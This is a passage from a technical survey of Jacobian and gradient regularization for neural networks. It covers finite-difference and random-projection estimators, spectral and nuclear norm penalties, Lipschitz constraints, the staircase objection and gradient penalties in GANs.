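The same method works for attacks that limit the change to each pixel. The direction is then $\mathrm{sign}(g)/\sqrt n$, which also has length one, where $n$ is the number of input components. The loss rises along it at the rate $\|g\|_1/\sqrt n$, so the penalty is the squared $L_1$ norm of $g$ divided by $n$. The factor of $1/n$ matters when comparing values of $\lambda$ between implementations. Ororbia and colleagues had also used a finite difference earlier. They penalized the change in loss between an example and an adversarially perturbed copy and never implemented the exact formula, according to Varga and colleagues.

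The substitute needs as many linear operations as double backpropagation, at least $4L-1$, because it runs a forward and a backward pass at each of the two inputs. Finlay and Oberman still found it faster than double backpropagation, by roughly 10% on networks sized for MNIST and 50% on those for CIFAR-10. The speedup presumably comes from the simpler computational graph and from how well existing software handles ordinary passes.

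Their full training times were as follows, with one consumer GPU for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, hours | ImageNet, hours |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2.1 | 20.3 |
| Finite-difference gradient penalty | 5.1 to 5.2 | 32.6 to 33.9 |
| Adversarial, seven attack steps | 10.8 to 12.1 | not run |

The penalty increased training time by a factor of 2.5 on CIFAR-10 and by 61 to 67% on ImageNet. Finlay and Oberman used finite differences because they thought double backpropagation would not scale to large networks, but Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues later used double backpropagation to train an ImageNet transformer.

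Finite differences need only first derivatives, so they work with FlashAttention and any other kernel that supports ordinary training. But dividing by a small step $\tau$ magnifies rounding errors. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, a loss between 0.5 and 1 is accurate only to about 0.002. Dividing by 0.01 turns this into an error of about 0.2 in the estimated gradient norm, and a smaller step would make it worse. The difference therefore needs higher precision than much of modern training uses.

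## Estimating the Jacobian norm with random projections

The exact Jacobian penalty needs one backward pass per class, because each row of the Jacobian is the input gradient of a different logit. Any other set of $C$ perpendicular unit vectors in the output space could replace the individual logits but would need just as many passes.

A random projection needs only one backward pass. The method draws a random vector $v$ with one entry per class, computes the number $v \cdot z$ from the logits $z$, and differentiates it with respect to the input. Since $v$ is a constant, the result is $J^\top v$, a randomly weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows. Varga and colleagues used the squared length of $J^\top v$ as a penalty in 2017. They called it SpectReg, and their TensorFlow version takes two statements. Hoffman and colleagues credit them with the same solution, and also analyzed the error and compared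 the estimate with the exact penalty.

### Why the estimate is right on average

Let $v$ be a random unit vector, equally likely to point in any direction of the $C$-dimensional output space. The claim is that

$$\|J\|_F^2 = C\;\mathbb{E}\,\|J^\top v\|_2^2 .$$

To prove it, expand the squared length:

$$\|J^\top v\|_2^2 = v^\top J J^\top v = \sum_{a,b} v_a v_b\,(JJ^\top)_{ab}.$$

Flipping the sign of one component of $v$ gives an equally likely vector, so $v_a v_b$ averages to zero when $a$ and $b$ differ. The squares $v_a^2$ all have the same average by symmetry, and they sum to one, so each averages to $1/C$. The average of $v^\top JJ^\top v$ is therefore $1/C$ times the sum of the diagonal entries of $JJ^\top$. These entries are the squared lengths of the rows of $J$, so their sum is $\|J\|_F^2$.

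The same proof works for other random vectors. Varga and colleagues show that any random vector $r$ for which $\mathbb{E}[rr^\top]$ is the identity matrix gives $\mathbb{E}\|J^\top r\|_2^2 = \|J\|_F^2$, with no factor of $C$. For example, the components of $r$ can be independent standard normal variables, or independent variables that are $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. These are all cases of Hutchinson's trace estimator, which estimates the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries from the matrix's products with random vectors.

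With $K$ independent unit vectors, the estimate is

$$\|J\|_F^2 \approx \frac{C}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|J^\top v_k\|_2^2 .$$

The factor $C$ is easy to omit by mistake. Hoffman and colleagues leave it out of this formula, although their exact identity and their algorithm include it. Varga and colleagues divide a normal vector by $\sqrt{C}$ in one definition, which shrinks the penalty by a factor of $C$, but their code omits this division. A penalty weight copied from one implementation to another can therefore be wrong by a factor of ten on MNIST and a thousand on ImageNet.

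### The algorithm

For a batch of $B$ examples, one training step works as follows.

1. Run the batch through the network, as for the ordinary loss, and keep the logits. Set a running total $R$ to zero.
2. For each example, draw $C$ independent standard normal numbers and divide the resulting vector by its length. The normal distribution favours no direction, so this gives a uniformly random unit vector $v_i$.
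3. Multiply each example's logits by its own random vector and add up the results over the whole batch to get one number, $s = \sum_i v_i \cdot z(x_i)$.
4. Differentiate $s$ with respect to all the inputs in one backward pass. The part belonging to $x_i$ is $J(x_i)^\top v_i$, because the other examples' logits do not depend on $x_i$.
5. Add up the squared lengths of these vectors, multiply by $C/(KB)$ and add the result to $R$.
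6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there are $K$ projections.
7. Add $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}R$ to the loss, differentiate with respect to the weights, and update them.

The last step is double backpropagation. Because $v$ does not depend on the weights, the gradient of the estimate is also correct on average, which matters more for training than the value of the penalty.

Batch normalization complicates step 4 because it rescales each unit using its mean and variance over the batch, so each example's logits also depend on all the other inputs in the batch. *Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks* solves the same problem for a different penalty by treating the batch's mean and variance as constants while computing the penalty.

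### How much a single projection varies

For the earlier example $J = \mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$, write the random unit vector as $v = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. The estimate is

$$2\,(4\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta) = 2 + 6\cos^2\theta .$$

The estimate ranges from 2 to 8, and its mean is 5, the correct squared norm. Since $\cos^2\theta$ has a variance of $1/8$, the estimate has a variance of $36/8 = 4.5$ and a standard deviation of 2.1, or 42% of the mean.

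The general formula follows from the singular values $\sigma_i$ of $J$. Rotating the output space does not change the distribution of $v$, so one can choose coordinates in which $JJ^\top$ is diagonal. The estimate is then $C\sum_i \sigma_i^2 v_i^2$. For a random unit vector, $v_i^4$ averages to $3/(C(C+2))$ and $v_i^2v_j^2$ to a third of that when $i$ and $j$ differ. Substituting these gives the formula that Hoffman and colleagues derived by integrating over all rotations:

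$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{2C}{C+2}\sum_i \sigma_i^4 \;-\; \frac{2}{C+2}\Big(\sum_i \sigma_i^2\Big)^2 .$$

In the example this is $17 - 12.5 = 4.5$, as before. The sum of the fourth powers is at most the square of the sum of the squares, so the variance relative to the squared mean satisfies

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}}{\|J\|_F^4} \;\le\; \frac{2(C-1)}{C+2}.$$

The bound is 0.5 for two classes, 1.5 for ten and just under 2 for a thousand, so the standard deviation of one estimate is at most about 1.4 times the mean for any network and number of classes. The worst case is a Jacobian with only one nonzero singular value. If all $C$ singular values are equal, every projection gives the exact value.

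Hoffman and colleagues speculate that the variance may be lower when there are many classes. From the formula, this appears to depend on how many singular values are large. With 1,000 classes, the relative variance would be 0.018 if there were 100 equal nonzero singular values, but almost 2 if there were just one nonzero singular value.

Other kinds of random vector give different variances. *Generalizing and Improving Jacobian and Hessian Regularization* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2022) gives the formulas for vectors with normal and $\pm1$ components, and the table shows the results for the example. The last column uses the same Jacobian with its two outputs rotated by 45 degrees, which leaves the singular values unchanged.

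| Random vector | Variance for diag(2, 1) | Variance after rotating the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Unit vector, times $\sqrt{2}$ | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Independent normal components | 34 | 34 |
| Components of $+1$ or $-1$ | 0 | 9 |
| One output chosen at random, times $\sqrt{2}$ | 9 | 0 |

Normal vectors give the highest variance because their length varies as well as their direction. This disadvantage shrinks as the number of classes grows, and Varga and colleagues saw no difference in practice between normalized and unnormalized vectors. Components of $\pm1$ give the lowest variance among vectors with independent components. A unit vector's components are not independent, so it can have lower variance still, as it does in the rotated example.

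### Averaging over a batch

Training uses the average penalty over a batch, so errors from different examples partly cancel. If 100 examples all have the Jacobian $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ and we draw a separate random vector for each, the standard deviation of the average falls from 2.1 to 0.21, or 4.2% of the true value. Three projections per example would reduce it further, to 0.12. In the worst case for ten classes, a batch of 100 reduces the relative error from 122% to 12%.

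These figures assume that the examples have Jacobians with similar norms. If one example's norm is far larger than the others', its error dominates the average and a larger batch helps little. Errors also average out over successive training steps, particularly with an optimizer that combines recent gradients. *Jacobian-Adaptive Weighting for Stability* (2026) relies on this to justify using a single $\pm1$ vector per step when training networks to simulate physical systems.

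Hoffman and colleagues tested whether the remaining noise matters. They trained a modernized LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST with batches of 100 and $\lambda = 0.01$, using either the exact penalty or an estimate from one or three projections. Over five runs of each, the differences in test accuracy and in the Jacobian norm on test images were negligible.

Cui and colleagues argue that the estimator's variance hinders training and generalization. They favour a spectral-norm penalty, which performed better in their experiments with larger networks. But that comparison changes the norm as well as the noise, so it doesn't show that noise alone caused the difference. The LeNet test isolates the noise, but only for ten classes and an easy dataset. A similar test with a thousand classes would be difficult to run because the exact penalty is so slow to compute.

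### Measured training time

With one projection, Hoffman and colleagues found that training LeNet on MNIST took about 1.3 times as long as plain training. The largest factor they observed was about 2, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. One would expect a factor of 2 from counting linear operations, and the lower figure for LeNet probably reflects fixed overheads, which make up much of a small network's running time. *Jacobian-Adaptive Weighting for Stability* calls the added time and memory virtually negligible, which seems too optimistic for a network of ordinary size.

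By the same count, each projection in a ReLU network adds about as many operations as plain training, so training with three projections would take about four times as long as training without the penalty. Since three projections gave no visible benefit over one on MNIST, a larger batch or a longer run is probably a better use of the time.

Hoffman and colleagues also derived an exact formula, which they call cyclopropagation, for the penalty's weight gradients in a fully connected network. For each layer, it multiplies the Jacobians of all the other layers in a cycle that runs from that layer down to the input, across to the output and back. This avoids random vectors but requires multiplying matrices together, whereas a projection only multiplies matrices by vectors.

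### Projecting on the input side

The random vector can also be a direction in the input space. Let $w$ have one entry per input component, with $\mathbb{E}[ww^\top] = I$. The same proof gives $\mathbb{E}\|Jw\|_2^2 = \|J\|_F^2$. The vector $Jw$ is the rate at which the logits change as the input moves along $w$. Forward-mode differentiation computes it together with the logits, as in tangent propagation. If $w$ is a random unit vector instead, the estimate must be multiplied by $n$, the number of input components, rather than by $C$.

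Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) compared output-side and input-side projections in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*. They wanted networks that respond, near each training example $x$, only to changes along $x$, so that every row of the Jacobian is a multiple of $x$. In experiments with a fully connected network on MNIST, a single output-side projection was the most effective way to produce this alignment and make the network robust. An output-side projection can also reuse the forward pass already recorded for the ordinary loss, while the standard PyTorch function for input-side projections runs the network forward again.

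They see an advantage in the input side because one can remove the component of $w$ along $x$, so that the penalty acts only on sensitivity to directions perpendicular to $x$. But the output side allows this too, since $J^\top v$ is also a vector in the input space and one can remove its component along $x$ before squaring.

For unit vectors, input-side projection is usually noisier in a classifier. The variance formula still applies with $n$ in place of $C$, and the variance grows with the dimension. For example, if the Jacobian of a ten-class network on 784-pixel images has ten equal singular values, an output-side projection has no error, while an input-side projection has a relative standard deviation of 44%.

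Projecting on the input side is more attractive for models with as many outputs as inputs, such as a network that predicts the next state of a physical system. *Jacobian Regularization Stabilizes Long-Term Integration of Neural Differential Equations* (2026) uses this approach to estimate the difference between a network's Jacobian and that of the system it models, without building either matrix.

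*Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) uses the same estimator for the opposite purpose, to keep a model from becoming too insensitive to its control inputs. It averages over five random normal vectors to get an estimate $\hat S$ of the squared norm, and penalizes $\max(0,\, g - \hat S)$, where $g$ is the target for that norm. Noise in $\hat S$ biases this penalty upward, because an estimate below $g$ incurs a penalty even if the true value is above $g$, and overestimates cannot offset it. Using several vectors reduces this bias, which an ordinary Jacobian penalty doesn't have.

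### From a random projection to the spectral norm

The spectral norm is the largest value that $\|J^\top v\|_2$ can take for a unit vector $v$, so a random $v$ gives only a lower bound on it, as Varga et al. and Etmann both point out. For $J = \mathrm{diag}(2,1)$, the bound can be anywhere from 1 to the true value of 2. With many classes, it can be far too low. If a thousand-class Jacobian has only one nonzero singular value, a random direction typically gives about 3% of the spectral norm. Despite its name, SpectReg therefore penalizes the Frobenius norm on average.

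Power iteration improves the bound by turning the random vector towards the direction of greatest sensitivity. Starting from $v$, it repeats

$$w \leftarrow \frac{J^\top v}{\|J^\top v\|_2}, \qquad v \leftarrow \frac{J w}{\|J w\|_2}.$$

Apart from the rescaling, each full round multiplies the component of $v$ along the $i$-th singular direction by $\sigma_i^2$, so the component with the largest singular value soon dominates. Starting from $v = (1,1)/\sqrt2$ in the example, the lengths before rescaling are 1.58, 1.84, 1.96 and 1.99. These are all lower bounds on the largest singular value, 2, and they approach it.

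*Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) proposed this as a penalty on the whole network's Jacobian. The penalty requires products with both $J^\top$ and $J$, which software that supports only backpropagation can compute. Since $J^\top v$ is linear in $v$, differentiating the scalar $w \cdot (J^\top v)$ with respect to $v$ gives $Jw$.

For ReLU networks, *Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks* gives a simpler method. The method passes $w$ forward through the layers with the biases removed and the same units active as for the original input, then passes the result back through the transposed layers. A single iteration was accurate enough for training. On a LeNet, the method took about a hundredth of the time needed to compute the spectral norm exactly. It was somewhat slower at large batch sizes than penalizing each layer's norm, but its error was much smaller.

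*Model-Aware Regularization For Learning Approaches To Inverse Problems* (2020) also found that, in a fully connected network, three iterations gave almost the same result as power iteration on an explicitly computed Jacobian. In a convolutional network, the explicit Jacobians of ten examples took up 16 gigabytes.

Power iteration can be slow when the largest singular values are close together. Cui and colleagues therefore use the Lanczos algorithm, which searches all linear combinations of the vectors computed so far, whereas power iteration keeps only the latest vector. Both methods spend most of their time on products with the Jacobian, so the broader search adds little computing time. After finding the most sensitive direction $v$, Cui and colleagues hold it fixed and train the network to reduce $\|J^\top v\|_2$.

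### The nuclear norm

A third penalty, the *nuclear norm* $\|J\|_*$, is the sum of the singular values and targets the number of directions in which the network is sensitive. The table compares it with the other two norms for a pair of Jacobians with the same Frobenius norm.

| Penalty | diag(2, 1) | diag($\sqrt5$, 0) | Singular values it pushes down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared Frobenius norm | 5 | 5 | All, in proportion to their size |
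| Spectral norm | 2 | 2.24 | Only the largest |
| Nuclear norm | 3 | 2.24 | All nonzero ones, equally |

The nuclear norm favours the second Jacobian, which responds to only one direction. Like an L1 penalty, it applies a constant push, which can drive small singular values to zero. This is useful if the data lie near a low-dimensional surface, because the network can then be insensitive to changes that lead away from it.

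The obvious way to compute this penalty requires the full Jacobian and its singular value decomposition. For a network that maps one 1,024 by 1,024 colour image to another, the Jacobian alone would occupy nearly 40 terabytes. Scarvelis and Solomon (2024), in *Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning*, avoid both by splitting the network into two parts, $f = g \circ h$, and penalizing

$$\tfrac12\big(\|J_h(x)\|_F^2 + \|J_g(h(x))\|_F^2\big).$$

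If $f = g \circ h$, the chain rule gives $J_f = J_g J_h$. For any factorization of a matrix into two factors, half the sum of the factors' squared Frobenius norms is at least the nuclear norm of the matrix, and some factorization achieves equality. For example, factoring $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ into two copies of $\mathrm{diag}(\sqrt2, 1)$ gives $\tfrac12(3+3) = 3$, which is its nuclear norm. The less even split into $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ and the identity gives 3.5. Training can therefore lower the penalty by balancing the two factors as well as by reducing the nuclear norm.

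Scarvelis and Solomon prove that the best achievable objective is the same with either penalty if $g$ and $h$ can be any smooth functions and the layer between them can be any size. For a particular network, the new penalty is an upper bound on the original and may not be tight.

They estimate both Frobenius norms with input-side projections but replace the derivative by a finite difference. For normal noise $\xi$ with a small standard deviation $\sigma$,

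$$\|J_h(x)\|_F^2 \approx \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|h(x+\xi) - h(x)\|_2^2 ,$$

and likewise for $g$. With one noise sample, this takes just one extra evaluation of each part and needs no second derivatives.

Scarvelis and Solomon tested their penalty on a problem with a known solution, in two and five dimensions. Training with it gave almost the same objective values as training with the exact nuclear norm. But the function in this test has only one output, so its Jacobian is a single row and the nuclear norm is the length of that row. The test therefore supports the equivalence of the two penalties but cannot show whether the new penalty reduces the Jacobian's rank.

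Walker and colleagues tried it in a setting where the Jacobian's rank does matter, because the alignment they wanted implies a rank-one Jacobian. The ordinary Frobenius penalty with one output-side projection still worked better in their MNIST experiments.

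## Penalties at data points compared with Lipschitz constraints everywhere

A Jacobian penalty lowers the average Jacobian norm over the training examples, whereas a Lipschitz constraint limits the network's sensitivity at every input. The best-known way to impose such a constraint is spectral normalization, which divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm. Each layer then stretches distances by a factor of at most 1, and so does the whole network.

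### What a global limit guarantees

The lower bound on the margin in terms of the Jacobian contains $M$, the largest Jacobian norm on the way to the decision boundary, which is hard to compute. A global Lipschitz constant $K$ is at least as large as $M$ for every example, so one can use it instead:

$$\text{margin} \;\ge\; \frac{\min_{k\ne y}(z_y - z_k)}{\sqrt2\,K}.$$

If the Lipschitz constant $K$ is 1 and the predicted class leads by 2, no perturbation shorter than 1.41 can change the prediction. This certifies the prediction against every attack within that distance, known or not. Any upper bound on $K$ also works, although a looser bound certifies a smaller distance.

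Penalizing the global constant also allows stronger theoretical results. Finlay and colleagues study functions that minimize the training loss plus $\lambda$ times the global Lipschitz constant. They prove that these functions converge to a single limit on the surface where the data lie as the amount of data grows. For losses that curve strongly enough, their bound on the average squared distance from the limit shrinks at the rate $(\log N / N)^{1/(m+2)}$, where $N$ is the number of examples and $m$ is the dimension of the surface. The rate doesn't depend on the number of layers, but it is slow. With $m = 10$, halving the bound takes more than 4,000 times as much data.

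Penalizing the Jacobian norm at the training examples does not certify a Lipschitz bound. If the average squared norm over 10,000 examples is 1, the norm could still be 100 at one of them. Finlay and colleagues warn that even the largest norm in the training set can grossly underestimate the Lipschitz constant $K$.

Their measurements show that the largest gradient norm can be far above the average. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the loss gradient had a mean norm of 1.90 on the test images and a maximum of 85. Penalizing the average norm reduced these to 0.59 and 32, so the maximum was still 54 times the mean. Adding a penalty on the largest norm in each batch reduced the maximum to 4.1 and hardly changed the mean. But this extra term was not reliable, since it left the maximum at 32 in a run with a ten times stronger penalty on the average.

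### What a global limit gives up

Rosca, Weber and colleagues argue in *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints* (2020) that constraining the whole input space makes no use of the training set's information about where inputs lie. Natural images are a tiny fraction of all possible images, so such a constraint applies mostly where there is no data.

A limit that is too low also prevents a good fit. Suppose two training examples from different classes are a distance $d$ apart, and each should have a logit gap of $g$ in favour of its own class. Going from one to the other changes the gap by $2g$, and the gap can change by at most $\sqrt2\,Kd$, so

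$$K \ge \frac{\sqrt2\, g}{d}.$$

With two classes, $K = 1$ and $d = 0.3$, the gap can be at most 0.21, which corresponds to a probability of 0.55 for the correct class. Raising $K$ to 10 allows a gap of 2.1 and a probability of 0.89. Multiplying all the inputs by 10 has the same effect because it makes the examples ten times as far apart.

Rosca and colleagues saw this in experiments on "two moons", a standard test problem with two interleaved crescents of points in the plane. Spectral normalization with a constant of 1 severely reduced a four-layer network's accuracy. Either raising the constant to 10 or scaling up the data gave a much better fit. A small gap can still have the right sign, so the limit on confidence does not by itself force errors. Presumably the network misclassified some points near the boundary in exchange for more confidence on the rest.

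A gradient penalty did not harm the fit in this way. Rosca and colleagues also measured the local Lipschitz constant in small neighbourhoods across the plane, using an exhaustive grid search in each. The penalty had its strongest effect near the training data, whereas spectral normalization reduced sensitivity everywhere on the plane. The penalty also constrained the spectral norms of individual layers only loosely.

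Constraining each layer separately can make the network less sensitive than the constraint allows. The earlier example had layers $\mathrm{diag}(4,1)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(1,2)$. Spectral normalization turns them into $\mathrm{diag}(1, 0.25)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(0.5, 1)$, which gives the network a Lipschitz constant of 0.5, although the constraint allows 1. Training could avoid this by making all the singular values close to 1, but *GraN-GAN* (2021) notes that this is difficult in practice.

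### The staircase objection

The main objection to penalizing derivatives only at the training examples runs as follows.

1. The ordinary loss depends only on the network's outputs at the training examples, and the penalty depends only on its derivatives there.
2. A sufficiently flexible network can produce any outputs and any derivatives at a finite number of distinct points.
3. It can therefore fit every example while being perfectly flat at each one, so that it pays no penalty.
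4. Since the targets differ, the output must still change somewhere. If it stays constant near the examples, it must change faster between them.
5. The objective therefore does not favour a function that is smooth everywhere, and may even favour one that jumps.

A staircase is the simplest example. Let the training inputs be 0, 1, 2 and 3, with targets equal to the inputs. The line $f(x) = x$ fits them perfectly, has a slope of 1 everywhere, and has a penalty of $\lambda/2$. The staircase is constant within 0.49 of each training input and rises by 1 in each remaining gap of 0.02. It fits equally well and its penalty is zero, but its slope in the gaps is 50. Narrowing the gaps to 0.001 raises the slope to 1,000 without changing the objective.

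A ReLU network needs only two hidden units per step. The step between 0 and 1, for instance, is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(50x - 24.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(50x - 25.5).$$

The objection is therefore correct about which functions minimize the objective, but it doesn't show that training finds the staircase, because gradient descent reaches only some of the functions a network can represent.

### The sine experiment

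Varga and colleagues tested whether it does. They drew 100 inputs uniformly between $-1$ and $1$, computed $\sin(5x)$ for each, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. They fitted a ReLU network with five hidden layers of 64 units, using the random-projection penalty, and measured the squared error against the true curve on a grid of 900 points, averaged over ten training sets.

| Penalty weight | Mean squared error ($10^{-5}$) |
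|---|---|
| 0 | 16.6 |
| 0.001 | 24.5 |
| 0.003 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 2.3 |
| 0.03 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 3.4 |
| 0.3 | 74.9 |
| 1 | 497.7 |

The best weight, 0.03, reduced the error by a factor of ten. Larger weights flattened the whole curve, not just the parts next to the training points, and very large weights ruined the fit. The increase in error at 0.001 has no obvious explanation and may be due to chance.

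The unit of $10^{-5}$ is probably a mistake. With this much noise, even estimating a constant from 100 points would give a mean squared error of about 10 in these units, so a flexible network could hardly get an error as low as 1.6. The tenfold improvement does not depend on the unit.

To test whether the network was simply too small to represent a staircase, Varga and colleagues built a second dataset that repeated every target at an input 0.001 to the right of the original. A network that fits both copies has to be level, on average, between them. The same network fit both, so they conclude that the optimization process, rather than a lack of capacity, keeps the network away from solutions with zero gradient at the training points.

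### How far the result carries

Varga and colleagues go further and say gradient descent is "unable" to find the pathological solutions. One small network on a one-dimensional problem cannot support such a general claim. Their inputs are about 0.02 apart and the sine wave has a period of 1.26, so each cycle contains about 63 training points, and penalizing the gradient at all of them covers nearly the whole curve. The same spacing in ten dimensions would require $10^{20}$ examples, and images have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

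The choice of ReLU may matter too. The gradient of a logit penalty omits the effect of ReLU units switching on or off, so gradient descent gets no signal that moving a kink past a training point would make the function flat there. A staircase needs kinks on both sides of every example, so this could partly explain why the network did not form one. If so, a smooth activation might behave differently.

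Later theory suggests that gradient descent can find the kind of solution the objection describes. In *An Infinite-Width Analysis on the Jacobian-Regularised Training of a Neural Network*, Kim and Yang (2023) studied very wide networks with smooth activations, a single output and a squared loss. They proved that, under some further conditions, training drives the whole objective, including the Jacobian penalty, to zero. Neither term can be negative, so such a network fits every target exactly and is flat at every training point.

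A function can be flat at the examples without jumping sharply between them. For example, the curve $3x^2 - 2x^3$ is flat at both $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and its slope between them never exceeds 1.5. Kim and Yang show that the trained network approaches the solution of a kernel regression, a classical method that fits the data with a weighted sum of fixed functions. This solution has the smallest norm of all the functions that match the targets and are flat at the examples, where the norm depends on the network's architecture, so it resembles the gentle curve more than the staircase.

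The penalty weight cancels out of their formula for the final function, so in this limit any positive weight eventually gives the same result. In the sine experiment the weight changed the error by a factor of hundreds, so the theory evidently doesn't describe that network, and it may not describe many practical ones. One of its conditions held on Kim and Yang's test data only for networks at least 11 layers deep with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Their measurements did not directly confirm that even a network with 8,192 units per layer had reached the regime the theorem assumes.

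Some trained networks have concentrated their changes away from the penalized points. In *Learning Smooth Neural Functions via Lipschitz Regularization*, Liu, Williams and colleagues (2022) trained a network to represent the outline of a cat when an extra input $t$ was 0 and a circle when $t$ was 1. They penalized the derivative with respect to $t$ at $t = 1/3$ and $t = 2/3$. The network became constant in $t$ at both points and made the whole change of shape within the interval below $1/3$. This example is harsher than ordinary training, because only two points were penalized and neither had a target, but it shows that gradient descent can find such a solution when the penalized points are sparse.

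Penalties at data points have also been tested in generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to produce realistic samples and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. In *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh (2019) trained discriminators on points from two overlapping clouds. With a gradient penalty only at the samples, the discriminator had tiny gradients at the training points and very large ones elsewhere. The same pattern appeared without any penalty, so the penalty didn't cause the problem, but it didn't prevent it either. This is probably due to saturation, since the penalty applied to the gradient of the discriminator's output probability, which is nearly zero wherever the discriminator is confident.

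For image classifiers, the evidence is mixed. In CIFAR-10 experiments by Finlay and colleagues, a penalty on training images reduced the mean gradient norm on test images to less than a third, so its effect extended beyond the penalized points. But test images come from the same distribution as training images. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) found that a trained classifier's Jacobian norm varies drastically with how close the input is to the training data, so smoothness at typical images is weak evidence of smoothness elsewhere.

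Some of the smoothness may also come from training. *The Geometric Occam's Razor Implicit in Deep Learning* (2021) argues that the learning rate implicitly controls the size of the gradients at the data points. Rosca and colleagues found that two handwritten-digit classifiers trained with different learning rates differed in smoothness throughout training, even at the same test accuracy. A penalty that works with one optimizer and learning rate might therefore let the network's output change more between examples when either is changed.

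A gradient penalty probably smooths a classifier near its training data, and often on similar new inputs. But the claim that gradient descent avoids staircase functions, which are flat at the training points and steep between them, is too strong in general.

### Penalizing between the examples

A natural remedy is to measure the derivative at more points. The best-known version comes from Wasserstein GANs, which replace the discriminator with a *critic*, a function $f$ trained to make its average output on real samples exceed its average on generated samples by as much as possible. This difference estimates the distance between the real and generated distributions. The definition of the distance requires $f$ to have a global Lipschitz constant of at most 1, since otherwise scaling up $f$ could increase the difference without limit.

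*Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) replaces the constraint with the penalty

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\|\nabla f(\tilde x)\|_2 - 1)^2\big], \qquad \tilde x = \alpha x + (1-\alpha)x',$$

where $x$ is a real sample, $x'$ is a generated one, and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1. This measures the gradient at random points on the line between the two samples. The target norm is 1 because the best possible critic has a gradient of norm 1 along the lines between certain matched pairs of real and generated points.

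Such a penalty detects the staircase. With one sample at 0 and the other at 1, the straight line has a slope of 1 and a penalty of 0. The staircase has a slope of 0 on 98% of the interval and 50 on the other 2%, so its average penalty is $0.98 \times 1 + 0.02 \times 49^2 = 49$.

Penalizing the gradient along lines between samples has two weaknesses. *On Convergence and Stability of GANs* (2017) objects that the argument for a norm of 1 applies to matched pairs, whereas the method pairs samples arbitrarily. It proposes penalizing the gradient only in small regions around real samples. The lines also cover very little of a high-dimensional space, so the penalty still doesn't guarantee any Lipschitz bound.

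It is also unclear whether norms below 1 should be penalized, since a Lipschitz limit only forbids norms above 1. The original work found that a two-sided penalty, which also applies to norms below 1, did slightly better in early tests, but it did not investigate this fully. *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) found that its estimates of the Wasserstein distance fluctuated more with the two-sided penalty than with its own alternative.

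Other GAN penalties push the discriminator's gradient towards zero. When the generator is perfect, no discriminator can distinguish its samples from real ones, so the ideal discriminator is constant. If the discriminator still has a nonzero gradient, it pushes the generator away from the solution. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) proves a convergence result for discriminators with these penalties.

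Thanh-Tung and colleagues push the gradient norm towards zero at points interpolated between samples. Along a line between two samples with different outputs, the average squared slope is lowest when the slope is constant, so this penalty also favours spreading the change evenly. In the example, the penalty is 1 for the straight line and 50 for the staircase. On the two clouds of points, this penalty produced the discriminator closest to the theoretical optimum. On ImageNet, the generator trained with it consistently had a better Inception score, a common measure of image quality and variety, than one trained with a zero-centred penalty only at the samples.

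### Keeping the network from becoming too flat

A target norm can also be useful at the training examples, when the network is too insensitive to its input. In *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) wanted a classifier that detects unfamiliar inputs. Their network maps an input to a feature vector and compares that vector with a typical one for each class. It treats the input as unfamiliar if its features are far from all of the typical vectors. The method fails if the network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones, a failure they call feature collapse.

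Let $S(x)$ be the sum over the classes of a similarity score that is 1 when the features match the class exactly and falls towards 0 with distance. The penalty is

$$\lambda\big(\|\nabla_x S(x)\|_2^2 - 1\big)^2 .$$

The two-sided penalty discourages both high and low sensitivity. On the two moons dataset, the network trained with it was certain on the training data and uncertain everywhere else, as intended. The results were much worse without the penalty or with a one-sided version that only discouraged norms above 1.

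van Amersfoort and colleagues admit that their explanation is speculative. The gradient of a single number gives one direction in the input space, so the penalty does nothing about sensitivity in the perpendicular directions. For a 784-pixel image there are 783 of these, and the features could still collapse along all of them.

### Curvature and local linearity

A penalty can also target how quickly the slope changes near each example, instead of measuring the slope at more points. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2019) penalize the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the input. In practice, curvature can be measured by comparing the gradient at $x$ with the gradient a short step away. This also works for ReLU networks, whose gradients change only at kinks. Qin and colleagues (2019) penalize departures from local linearity, measured as the largest difference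 between the loss and its first-order expansion within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the example. This quantity appeared earlier as $\omega(\varepsilon)$, the part of an attacker's gain that a gradient penalty leaves out.

The earlier logit $z_1 = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(100x - 1)$ is flat at $x = 0$ but falls steeply from $x = 0.01$. A local-linearity penalty at $x = 0$ with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ would detect this fall, because the expansion around $x = 0$ predicts a value of 1 at $x = 0.05$ and the true value is $-3$, a discrepancy of 4. With $\varepsilon = 0.005$ the penalty would detect nothing, because the logit is flat over that range.

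These penalties thus extend control from a point to a small ball around it. They would not penalize the staircase unless the ball reached the jump, which starts 0.49 away from the nearest example. They also take more computation, because finding the largest departure from linearity requires a search much like the attack in adversarial training.

### One layer at a time

Another group of penalties applies the Jacobian norm to each layer separately. Varga and colleagues trace this to Gu and Rigazio (2014), who used it as a cheaper approximation to the full penalty. Martnishn (2026), in *DREG*, proposes a recent version for its own sake:

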